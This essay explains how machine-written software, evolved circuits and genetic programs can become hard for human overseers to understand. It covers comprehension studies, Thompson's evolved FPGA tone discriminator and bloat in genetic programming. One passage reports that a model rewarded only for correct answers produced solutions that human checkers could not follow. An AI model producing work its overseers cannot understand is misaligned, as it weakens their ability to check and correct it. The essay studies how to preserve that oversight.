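# Keeping AI-written successor systems legible to human overseers

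## What it means for a machine-written system to be legible

Legibility is the degree to which a competent person, in the time available, can explain a system, predict what it will do and change it safely. Opacity is the lack of legibility, whatever its cause. Both terms apply to any engineered system, but they matter particularly in AI because AI systems now write much of the software that engineers use to build the next AI systems. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that entered the company's codebase by May 2026. A successor system is an AI system built at least partly by an earlier one.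 People are meant to oversee that work, which raises the question of what they must be able to follow.

### One function, two versions

The Gregorian calendar makes every fourth year a leap year, except that a century year is one only if 400 divides it. Two Python functions apply the rule:

```python
def leap_plain(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
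    return year % 4 == 0

def leap_fast(year):
    return ((year * 1073750999) & 3221352463) <= 126976
```

The `%` sign gives the remainder of a division, and `&` keeps only the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers. Both functions return the right answer for every year from 0 to 102,499. Anyone who knows the calendar rule can check the first function in under a minute.

The second function, from *A leap year check in three instructions* (Hüffner, 2025), needs more explanation. Hüffner chose the form of the formula (multiply, mask, compare) and then used a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions, to find the three constants in about half an hour. The multiplication copies the last two binary digits of the year to the top of the product, where any 1 means that the year is not divisible by 4. The middle of the product contains a run of five 1s whenever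 the year is a multiple of 100, and also for some other years, none of which are divisible by 4. The lowest four binary digits are all 0 exactly when the year is divisible by 16, which for a multiple of 100 is the same as being a multiple of 400. The mask keeps only these three groups of digits, and the function returns `True` if the result is no greater than a fixed limit. The year 2000 gives 126,976, which is exactly the limit, so it is a leap year; 2100 gives 126,988, so it is not. The multiplier has a small rounding error whose effect grows with the year, and at 102,500 it becomes large enough that the function wrongly returns `True`.

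In Hüffner's benchmark, the fast version was 3.8 times as fast as the standard one on random years but about 6% slower when the year was always 2025. Cook (2025), in *A bit-twiddling marvel*, admired the function but called it cryptic and doubted that its efficiency would ever matter.

Suppose an engineer has five minutes to adapt each version to the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year without exception. She can adapt the first by deleting four lines, but for the second she has to work out which digits of which constants encode the century rule, and a wrong guess may still produce a function that runs and is right for most years. She could adapt the second version in an afternoon with the help of Hüffner's article.

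### A reader, a time budget and a question

The same engineer would find the fast version easier if she had devised it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of familiarity. Each of the 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one small Java method by hand, generated another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The experimenters then planted four or five faults in the code for each task and, without prior warning, asked the participants to find them. The estimated time per fault was 32.5 seconds in code they had written, 41.6 seconds in code they had generated and 87.2 seconds in code they had never seen. Memory explains part of the gap: participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own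 work, against 34% in the generated code. Generating a method had taken about 14 and a half minutes, against nearly 25 to write one by hand. Understanding that a developer skips at this stage and has to acquire later is now called "cognitive debt". The study used only single methods, and three participants who had noticed little difference expected it to grow with the size of the task.

The names in a program also affect how well people understand it. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines a program's comprehensibility for a population as the mean accuracy with which people from that population can use the program after studying it briefly. The programs it tested were logical rules. One of them makes `p(X,Y)` true if `p1(X,Z)` and `p1(Z,Y)` are true, which is hard to understand until someone replaces `p1` with `parent` and it becomes clear that the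 rule defines a grandparent. Comprehension depended on both the complexity of the rules and whether they contained anonymous names like `p1`. In a second experiment, people could not work out a relation from examples alone, but they applied it correctly once they had the definition that a learning program had found. So a machine's discovery can be legible to people who could not have made it. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie had proposed as a standard that the machine should teach its result to a person, who should then do better than someone who has studied only the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) revives this proposal and adds that different scientists may need different explanations.

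How legible a system seems also depends on what its readers are asked about it. *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) distinguishes what a piece of code does, what it should do and what its author intended, and a reader may know one of these without the others. It also distinguishes comprehension, which a person achieves, from comprehensibility, which is a quality of the code, and readability, which is how easily someone can get through the text. Code can be easy to read but hard to understand. Researchers have tested comprehension in many ways, and most of the few studies that compare common measures have found no correlation between them. A high score for finding planted faults is therefore weak evidence that the same people could extend the program.

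### Correctness, access and weights

A program is correct if it meets its specification, a separate statement of what the program must do. Hüffner proved that `leap_fast` is correct over its stated range, but the proof does not make the line of code easier to read. A function whose whole body is `return year % 4 == 0` is legible but wrong. It would pass every test on the years 1901 to 2099, but a reader who knows the calendar would see at a glance that the century rule is missing.

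Passing tests is even weaker than having a proof. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests would not have gone into the project. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human changes that the projects had in fact adopted. Their objections included poor style, breaking other code and failing to solve the problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had a single attempt at each task, so the exact share is out of date, but the reason for the gap is more lasting. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests are not a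 general standard for solving the task.

Overseers need access to source code to read it, but access doesn't ensure that they can understand it, even when every character is visible, as in `leap_fast`. In a large codebase, the obstacle is more often time, because an overseer may have permission to open every file but only enough time to read one in a hundred.

Understanding a neural network's weights is a different problem from understanding its code. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on its weights, a great many numbers set by training. An engineer may understand every line of the training program and still not know why the resulting network gives a particular answer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for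 a piece of AI research, who must answer without help from AI. Those people would have to show a deep understanding of the design, the behaviour of the implementation and the process that led to it, and a good familiarity with the results. They would not have to explain the root causes of the model's behaviour, which nobody in the field can yet do reliably. This exemption makes the requirement feasible, but it leaves out the weights, which produce most of the system's behaviour, and readable source code does not reveal every trait of the resulting model.

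### The parts of a successor system

The boundary is easier to see with the parts laid out.

| Part | What it is | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The programs that feed data to the network and adjust its weights | Yes, it is ordinary program text |
| Architecture | The network's layers and the connections between them | Yes, usually as part of the training code |
| Optimiser | The rule that turns the network's errors into changes to its weights | Yes, though the reason a rule works may be obscure |
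| Data | The text, images and other examples that the network learns from | In samples; the whole is far too large |
| Scaffold | The ordinary software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow | Yes, as code and written instructions |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | No, they are not text in any useful sense |

A small project by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has most of these parts. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, describes an AI agent that repeatedly edits a training script of about 630 lines, which holds the architecture, the optimiser and the training loop. Each version trains a small language model for five minutes, and the agent keeps the changes that improve its score. The person edits only the written instructions to the agent. One person could read the script in an afternoon, but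 no amount of time spent reading the weights from each run would let them understand those weights.

### How machines write code

Evolutionary search begins with a population of candidates, often random ones, which may be programs, circuits or network designs. The computer runs every candidate, scores it with a fitness function and keeps the high scorers. It copies these with small random changes (mutation) or splices pieces of two of them together (crossover), and repeats the cycle over many generations. When the candidates are programs, the method is called genetic programming. The result has no author in the usual sense, so one of Wyrich's three questions, what the author intended, has no answer. The score also covers only what the designer chose to measure. If a tidy candidate and a tangled one behave alike in the trials, they score alike, and the tangled one is as likely to be kept.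 Hüffner's solver was not evolutionary, but its constants also only had to give the right outputs. It helped him afterwards that he had picked a small formula himself and knew where to look.

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from an enormous collection of text that includes code, to predict the next fragment of a document. It writes a program one fragment at a time, basing each on the request and the fragments before it. Since people wrote most of the code it learned from for other people, its output tends to have sensible names, comments and a familiar layout. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared model-written and human code on 2,735 tasks and found them broadly comparable in overall readability, with different kinds of flaw. According to *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), the human code that models learn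 from also contains small confusing patterns, some of which raise human readers' error rates by as much as 60%.

Further training can also remove the human habits. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that had learned from human-written mathematics and was then rewarded only for correct final answers to school problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked the same problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution grew slower and less accurate. When the researchers instead rewarded solutions that a smaller model could check, legibility stayed at its original level, but the model solved fewer problems than the one trained for correctness alone. The paper calls this difference a "legibility tax". Its evidence concerns mathematical prose, and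 for code it offers only the illustration of a sorting routine that a capable AI might make efficient and unreadable. But the same mechanism operates in evolutionary search, where the score also leaves out readability. In a loop like Karpathy's, human habits shape the changes a language model proposes, but the score determines which changes accumulate.

### What an overseer needs it for

Reading can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the missing century rule. Bodkin and colleagues note that in a successor system, a flaw in the development work may pass into the trained model, where it can be undetectable and where removing it means retraining. Someone who understands a system can also predict its behavior in conditions the tests did not cover. For example, someone who has followed the rounding error in `leap_fast` knows that it will fail for the year 102,500, which testing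 up to the year 9999 would not reveal.

Legibility also matters for responsibility. Bodkin and colleagues hold that whoever directed a piece of work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, however much AI did, and that approval without comprehension is meaningless. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) judges generated code both on its technical correctness and on whether the way of working supports human understanding and accountability. Legibility matters for repair as well. Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on, and it quotes an employee on the days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Wyrich cites field studies in which developers spent 58% and 70% of their working time understanding programs, so code that is harder to follow adds to what is already the largest part of their job. Developers disagree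 about whether people must do this reading themselves or can leave it to AI reviewers.

Three safeguards might keep successor systems legible. Simplicity pressure is any rule that makes a search or training run favour smaller or simpler candidates, in the hope that they are easier to follow. Short code can still be hard to follow, as with `leap_fast`, the much shorter of the two functions. Modularity divides a system into parts with many connections inside each part and few between parts, so a reader can take one part at a time. Review tooling is software that helps people check code, including tests, style checkers, automated reviewers and programs that verify proofs.

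## Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to design an electronic circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. The circuit ran on a reconfigurable chip and used very few parts, and at first nobody, including Thompson, could explain how it worked. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) presented it as the first circuit evolved directly on that kind of chip, with every candidate tested on the real hardware rather than in simulation. It is probably the best-known product of evolvable hardware, the field that applies evolutionary search to electronics. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley recommend judging circuits in this field as black boxes, by what they do rather than how they do it.

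### A chip that software can rewire

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the user can change after manufacture. It holds a grid of small cells, and on-chip memory sets what each cell computes and where its inputs come from. Writing new bits to that memory changes the physical circuit. The bits are switch settings rather than program instructions, which a processor carries out one after another.

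Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, a chip with 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours, compute a simple logical function and pass other signals straight through. Eighteen bits described each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits, called the genotype, described a whole candidate circuit. No setting could damage the chip, so the search could try any string.

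The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Most digital circuits have a clock, a signal that ticks at a fixed rate and synchronizes their parts. A circuit with a clock can do the task easily by counting ticks, but Thompson supplied no clock or other outside component that could measure time. Each cell reacts within 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the waves lasts 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, so the cells had to produce behaviour about five orders of magnitude slower than their own. Many people thought this was impossible.

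### Five thousand generations

The search began with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip and played it ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst, and the computer worked out the fitness:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

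Here $i_t$ is the integrator's reading at the end of burst $t$, $S_1$ is the set of 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ is the set of 10 kHz bursts. A circuit scores well if its average output differs between the tones, and because of the absolute value it doesn't matter which tone gives the higher voltage. The constants are $k_1 = 1/30730.746$ and $k_2 = 1/30527.973$. Thompson chose them by experiment so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. With both constants set to 1, the search got stuck on such circuits. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, had failed because small improvements didn't raise the score.

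To make the next generation, the computer kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. It spliced two parents together with a probability of 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. Each test took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

The best of the random circuits gave a constant 5 volts for every input. After 220 generations, the best circuit roughly copied its input. At generation 2,550 the output had waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", and by generation 2,800 the voltages for the two tones had swapped. The last stray spikes vanished at around generation 4,100. Thompson continued the search and took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. It gave a steady 0 volts for the low tone and 5 volts for the high one,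 and switched between them with no visible delay.

### Finding the cells that mattered

The finished circuit had many tangled feedback paths. Thompson first traced every route through the wires and cells that led to the output. He counted every input of a cell as a possible influence, even if the cell's logical function ignored it, because nobody knew how these cells behaved in continuous feedback loops. About half of the cells and wires were on these routes. On the diagram, the rest appeared to have no function, like the introns in evolved programs.

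Thompson then tested the cells. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and ran a longer version of the fitness test. If the score had not dropped, the program left the clamp in place and tried another cell. This method failed in the top-left corner, where clamping one cell had too small an effect for the test to detect, but clamping all of them noticeably harmed performance. Thompson checked those cells by hand and watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch rare spikes. He eventually reduced the working circuit to 32 cells.

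The diagram of what remained included a few cells, shaded grey, that the first step had removed. No path led from them to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner did slight damage, causing some unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping the one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely. Two working connections crossed that cell, but its own output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that the grey cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

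An engineer who relied on a correct wiring diagram to tidy up this circuit would have deleted a cell that the circuit needed.

### Heat and a change of place

During the search, the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C. At that temperature, the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, so both tones were well clear of the range in which the output flickered. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. The response shifted both times, so that the output for the high tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts on the hot chip and the output for the low tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts on the cold one. This did not surprise him, because the circuit's only time reference was the natural speed of its components, which varies with temperature.

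Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been the best lost about 7% of its fitness, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the population back, the circuit that had been the best again lost fitness, but another worked perfectly. His Sussex colleague Layzell (1998) wrote in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that the circuit "failed to work" in another area of the chip, a stronger claim than a 7% loss supports. Performance also fell on another chip of the same model.

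### Physics outside the designer's model

Engineers treat the cells of an FPGA as logic gates that deal only in 0s and 1s. Physically, each cell is a group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally moves quickly to its highest or lowest voltage. The digital description holds as long as designers follow certain rules. The most important is that a signal may loop back to where it started only at set moments, usually provided by a clock, so that every cell has time to settle. Thompson's search had no such rule and kept any arrangement that scored well, including ones that depended on voltages and delays that the digital model leaves out.

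People follow the rules because they could not design large circuits otherwise. Thompson describes the standard strategy as breaking a system into parts that someone can understand, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at higher levels. To design his circuit on paper, an engineer would have had to consider equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it at once. The circuit had no modules, which he attributed to the fact that nothing in the encoding favoured them. He thought it reasonable to claim that it used much less silicon than a human design would, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) argues more generally that conventional methods consider only constrained regions of the space of possible circuits and that evolution can reach some of the others.

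Everything that determines the result of the leap-year function `leap_fast` is at least in its code. But a reader could have all 1,800 bits of Thompson's circuit, with full documentation of what each one does, and still lack facts that determine its output.

One of Thompson's earlier circuits suggests that those missing facts were a bigger obstacle than the tangle of loops. Layzell recounts that Thompson had evolved a slow oscillator in a computer simulation, using 100 fast gates and, again, no component to provide a delay. The simulator contained everything that could affect the result. Analysis showed that the circuit combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, which produced a slow beat. An oscillator is simpler than a tone discriminator, so the comparison is only suggestive.

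Evolving in simulation has the opposite problem. Gordon and Bentley report that John Koza's group evolved many analogue circuits in a simulator but could not build them, because the designs relied on behaviour that real parts do not allow, such as extremely high currents. A search can produce designs that depend on anything that affects their score, including AI-written kernels that are scored by running them on real chips.

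### The later analysis

Layzell doubted that anyone would ever find out exactly how the discriminator worked. Test equipment could not reach the individual cells inside an FPGA, and no practical simulation covered all the physics that might matter. He and Thompson still spent months studying the circuit, mostly by indirect methods.

They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate and drew a logic diagram with three parts. The diagram predicted that whenever the input was high, two of the parts would lock into fixed values within 20 nanoseconds, and the third, a loop that stored the output, would also settle. Measurements matched this prediction. The output changed only after the input fell, and it reached its correct value within 200 nanoseconds. That value depended on how long the input had just been high (50 microseconds for the high tone, 500 for the low one), so something was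 measuring the length of the pulse while all three parts were static.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the chip's pins one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but when it did work, they saw no activity. They used two cells as a detector to check for very brief circulating pulses and found none. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate chips distinguished between the tones.

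Thompson and Layzell also used the records of the evolutionary run to study the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the length of the pulse. Its immediate predecessor had an identical logic diagram but always oscillated at the lower frequency. In the final circuit, one part starts to oscillate in a similar way when the input falls, and the other two parts turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell could reproduce this last stage in simulation. It depends on precise delays in the signals between the parts, and the grey cells all lie on or next to the paths of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells.

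They never established how the length of the pulse affects the start of the oscillation. They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, and they ruled out most other explanations, including heat from the chip.

The analysis settled a practical worry that an evolved circuit might behave well for months and then change, which tests lasting a few seconds would never reveal. Thompson and Layzell found that the whole circuit returned to a fixed logical state every time the input went high, so a slow change in its behaviour was very unlikely. They could predict this without being able to explain the timing mechanism, but only after months of work on 32 cells.

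Layzell also addressed the problem of access by building a test board on which an engineer can measure the circuit at any point. The board has about 1,500 electronic switches that connect up to six plug-in boards of components. Because the switches are semiconductors, an evolved circuit could come to depend on their quirks, and Layzell planned to check for this by rebuilding circuits with plain resistors in their place. This access makes it possible to explain a circuit, but an engineer still has to work out the explanation. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a circuit that Layzell and a colleague, Jon Bird, evolved to be an oscillator. It worked instead as a radio, picking up signals from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell found that even evolved circuits that followed the rules were often impenetrable.

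### What the retellings changed

Popular accounts have made the circuit sound stranger than it was. Davidson's magazine article *Creatures from Primordial Silicon* introduced it as a machine "that nobody understands". That is now too strong, since most of the circuit has been explained and the main thing still unexplained is one physical effect. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) puts the number of working gates at 37, but Thompson counted 32. It also states that the circuit could no longer tell the tones apart when Thompson disabled any one of five unconnected cells. He reported a severe effect for only one grey cell and small effects for those in the top-left corner.

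The same article calls magnetic flux the most likely explanation for the influence of these cells. Science Frontiers (1998) had said only that Thompson thought electromagnetic coupling was possible. He had named it as one of two candidates, and neither he nor Layzell reported measuring a magnetic link between cells. They found that the grey cells affect the timing of nearby signals, which could happen in more than one way.

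### Newer chips

For about two decades, almost nobody could repeat this kind of experiment. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, blame the loss of Xilinx's XC6200 series. Xilinx had published what every configuration bit in these chips did, but it discontinued them, and manufacturers began to keep their formats secret and encrypt them. Other writers give more weight to slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Work resumed after outsiders reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

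Whitley and colleagues first loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four nominally identical chips. It ran at 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, depending on the chip. They then evolved a pulse oscillator without a clock, using a population of 50 over 100 generations. On two other chips the evolved circuit produced no output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. In 2021 they were still working to recreate the tone discriminator. Their experiments confirm that circuits of this type depend on a particular chip and temperature, but do not test the unexplained timing mechanism.

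### More robust, or easier to understand?

To keep evolved circuits from depending on one chip, Thompson planned to score every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He called the apparatus the Evolvatron in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley, he took the final population of the tone experiment and evolved it further on five FPGAs, which he kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. Layzell thought this was the only practical approach, but worried that it would stop evolution from finding useful physical effects.

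Evolving a circuit under varied conditions does little by itself to make it legible. It penalises a circuit that relies on a quirk of one chip, but a circuit can pass on all five chips by relying on an effect that they share and the digital model omits. That circuit would work in more places, but the model still wouldn't fully explain how.

In a later experiment, Thompson and Layzell kept the varied conditions and added a 6 MHz clock signal, which evolution was free to use or ignore. The resulting circuit used it, and this time a digital simulation behaved exactly like the real hardware. This made the circuit more legible, because an engineer can inspect any signal in the simulation and try out a change before making it on the chip. The design was still unconventional. The simulation showed many transient signals, and Thompson concluded that evolution can find circuits that obey the digital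 model but that a human designer would not come up with. Because the experiment combined the clock with varied conditions, it cannot show how much each contributed.

Gordon and Bentley describe a more direct way to keep an evolved circuit within a model that people can use. Adrian Stoica and colleagues tested some circuits in each generation in simulation and others in hardware, which favours designs that behave the same in both. Julian Miller's group went further and allowed only ordinary logic components with no feedback. They evolved many one-bit and two-bit adders, compared them by eye, and worked out that in all of them each stage passes its carry to the next, as in addition on paper. Engineers already knew that principle, and the circuits were tiny. Even a three-bit multiplier was difficult to evolve.

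## Bloat and introns in genetic programming

In the early 1990s, researchers who bred programs by evolutionary search noticed that the average program size often hardly changed for a number of generations and then climbed rapidly, with no matching rise in fitness. They called this growth "bloat". The programs also contained many parts that had no effect on the result, which researchers called "introns", after the stretches of DNA that a cell does not use when it builds a protein.

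Not all growth is bloat, because a run usually starts with small random programs that may have to become longer before they can handle every test. But a bloated program takes more computing time, may do worse on new data and is harder to interpret. Unlike Thompson's circuit, an evolved program has everything that determines its output in its text, but it is hard for a reader to find which parts of the text affect the output.

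### Programs as trees

Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. Each branching point holds an operation, such as addition, and the branches below it lead to its inputs. The leaves, at the ends of the branches, hold variables and constants. The computer works up from the leaves to the root at the top, which gives the output. A program's size is its number of nodes, counting both operations and leaves, so `x * x` has a size of three.

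Crossover picks a random node in each of two parents and exchanges the subtrees that start there. Suppose the parents are `x * x + 1` and `(x - 3) * 2`, which have five nodes each. If crossover exchanges the `1` for the `x - 3`, the children are `x * x + (x - 3)`, with seven nodes, and `1 * 2`, with three. Both are valid programs, and together they still have ten nodes. Mutation replaces a random subtree with a new one, or changes a single node, for example from `+` to `-`.

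### Code that has no effect

This tree has nine nodes:

```
          +
        /   \
      *       *
     / \     / \
    x   x   0   -
               / \
              x   3
```

The expression computes the square of x, because the right-hand branch multiplies `x - 3` by zero. A programmer could delete six of the nodes and keep only `x * x`.

Random changes don't affect those six nodes equally. Crossover could replace `x - 3` with any expression and the output would still be the square of x, provided that the arithmetic never produces an error or an infinite value. Researchers call code that can be replaced this way inviable. The `0` is also unnecessary, but if mutation changed it to 1, the output would become x² + x − 3. Other code is redundant but still contributes to the result. `NOT (NOT x)` always equals `x`, so a programmer could shorten it, but changing either operation or the variable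 usually alters the result.

*Complexity Compression and Evolution* (Nordin and Banzhaf, 1995) adds a distinction that matters when deleting introns. A global intron has no effect for any valid input, while a local intron has no effect on the inputs used to measure fitness but may affect others. Suppose a program is meant to square its input, and its fitness is measured only on 0, 1, 2 and 3. A program that returns `x * x` if x is less than 4 and 0 otherwise gets full marks, but the part that returns 0 is a local intron that makes the program wrong from 4 upwards.

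Deleting the local intron would improve the program here, but in other cases deletion does harm. For example, the two century checks in `leap_plain` would look like introns if the tests covered only the years 1901 to 2099.

### Working code shrinks while the program grows

Nordin and Banzhaf argued that evolution favours short working code even when whole programs get longer. They tested this on a simple simulated computer that adds, subtracts and multiplies numbers held in a few memory slots. Each program was a list of instructions, and crossover swapped blocks of instructions between programs. A population of 2,000 programs had to reproduce a polynomial with large constants from ten pairs of inputs and outputs.

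To find the introns, Nordin and Banzhaf replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing. If the program still gave the same ten outputs, they counted the original instruction as an intron. Thompson similarly clamped the cells of his circuit one by one.

Between generations 2 and 7, the programs' error fell quickly and their length changed little. Then the working part shrank. Finally, total length grew exponentially, while the working part stayed short and average fitness kept improving. In longer runs, the growth continued without limit.

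Their explanation starts from what crossover does to a program. Most often it made the program far worse, and the next most common result was no change at all. A program whose code is mostly introns is more likely to come through crossover with its behaviour intact. Nordin and Banzhaf expressed this as an "effective fitness", which determines how many working copies of a program reach the next generation:

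$$f_e = f\left(1 - p_c\,\frac{C_e}{C_a}\,p_d\right)$$

Here $f$ is the ordinary fitness, $p_c$ is the probability that a program undergoes crossover, $C_e$ is its working length, $C_a$ is its total length, and $p_d$ is the probability that crossover within the working code makes the program worse.

If $p_c = 0.9$ and $p_d = 0.8$, a program with ten working instructions and no introns loses 72% of its fitness in this formula. Adding 90 introns reduces the loss to 7.2%. Shorter working code also reduces the loss, sometimes enough to outweigh a drop in ordinary fitness. A program with a fitness of 10 and 20 working instructions out of 40 has an effective fitness of 6.4. If it loses ten working instructions and one point of fitness, its effective fitness rises to 6.84, so the worse program spreads faster. Nordin and Banzhaf regarded this as undesirable in most uses.

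A short working part helps a reader only after someone has separated it from the rest of the program. The published measurements come from a single problem, although other selection rules produced the same general pattern.

### Why programs grow

The formula also contains the oldest explanation of bloat, which is that introns protect programs from crossover. Crossover usually damages working code, so programs padded with introns have more children that still work, and the padding accumulates over the generations.

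Removal bias depends instead on the sizes of the pieces that crossover moves. Code that has no effect tends to be near the bottom of a tree, in subtrees that are smaller than average. In the nine-node tree above, crossover could replace the `3` with a subtree of 50 nodes without doing harm, whereas removing the whole left-hand branch would ruin the program. So the children that keep their parent's fitness have usually lost a small piece and gained one of average size.

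Another group of researchers attributed growth to drift. Long programs vastly outnumber short ones, and above a certain size, the share of programs with a given fitness hardly depends on length. A search that wanders among equally good programs will therefore mostly find longer ones. Langdon, a computer scientist, illustrated this in a 2004 tutorial with a standard problem in which an artificial ant must follow a twisting trail of 89 food pellets. The smallest solutions have 11 nodes, and only 12 of them exist. By his figures, random search needs about 400,000 programs to find a solution if they all have 18 nodes and about 4.7 million if they all have 500. Solutions therefore make up a much smaller share of programs at 500 nodes, but the number of possible programs increases so fast with size that long solutions still far outnumber short ones.

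A later explanation of bloat, crossover bias, does not involve introns. Crossover leaves the average size of programs unchanged but produces many tiny ones, including single nodes. These can almost never solve a problem of practical interest, so selection discards them and the average size of the parents goes up. Crossover then produces more tiny programs, and the cycle repeats.

### Testing the explanations

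In his doctoral research, Soule tested protection as a cause of growth on three problems from very different fields. He found that protection definitely caused some of the growth but not all of it. Removal bias also occurred and was large enough to explain the rest. Sparse trees grew faster than bushy ones.

Bloat does not require crossover, however. *Fitness Causes Bloat* describes runs of the ant problem in which only mutation changed the programs. It compares runs with and without selection for fitness and concludes that selection causes the growth. In *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) judged protection an incomplete explanation and attributed bloat mainly to how fitness is distributed over the space of possible programs.

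Soule and Heckendorn (2002) came to a different view in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming*. Adding single-node mutations made programs grow more. These mutations do not lengthen a program, but they can damage it, and under the protection hypothesis more damage should give padded programs a greater advantage. They also found that removing a larger branch in crossover tended to harm fitness more, while the size of the branch added mattered much less. The removal bias hypothesis requires this asymmetry, which they thought counted against drift.

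Sean Luke challenged the role of introns in *Code Growth Is Not Caused by Introns* (2000). If inviable code drives bloat, preventing it from spreading should slow growth, but when Luke did this, the trees grew faster. He argued that inviable code accumulates because trees grow, rather than the other way round. In 2003 he proposed that growth depends on how deep in the tree changes occur. Changes far from the root tend to do less harm, whether or not the code there has any effect, and the subtrees they replace are small. Surviving children therefore tend to have exchanged a small subtree for one of ordinary size, so the trees grow.

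Luke's account resembles removal bias but does not require the removed code to be useless. It is compatible with the asymmetry that Soule and Heckendorn measured. His experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that introns are the main cause of growth, though protection may still contribute. The field has not settled on one explanation. Removing inviable code during a run may shorten each program without keeping the next generation small.

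### How selection changes the average size

Whatever the cause, it is possible to calculate how much selection changes the average size. Let a population have $N$ programs, where program $i$ has size $\ell_i$ and fitness $f_i$, and let $\bar\ell$ and $\bar f$ be the averages. Assume that a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, which makes it $f_i/(N\bar f)$. The expected size of a parent is then the sum of each size times its chance, and the expected change from the current average is:

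$$\sum_i \ell_i\,\frac{f_i}{N\bar f} \;-\; \bar\ell \;=\; \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i f_i - \bar\ell\,\bar f}{\bar f} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\bar f}$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)$, is positive if longer programs tend to be fitter and negative if they tend to be less fit. Its relation to the expected change in program size is a form of Price's theorem, a general result about selection from evolutionary biology. Crossover that treats both parents alike removes as many nodes as it adds, on average, so it does not change the expected size further.

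If four programs have sizes 5, 10, 15 and 20 and fitness 2, 3, 5 and 6, their average size is 12.5 and their average fitness is 4. The covariance between size and fitness is 8.75, so the expected average size rises by 8.75/4, or about 2.19, to 14.69 in one generation.

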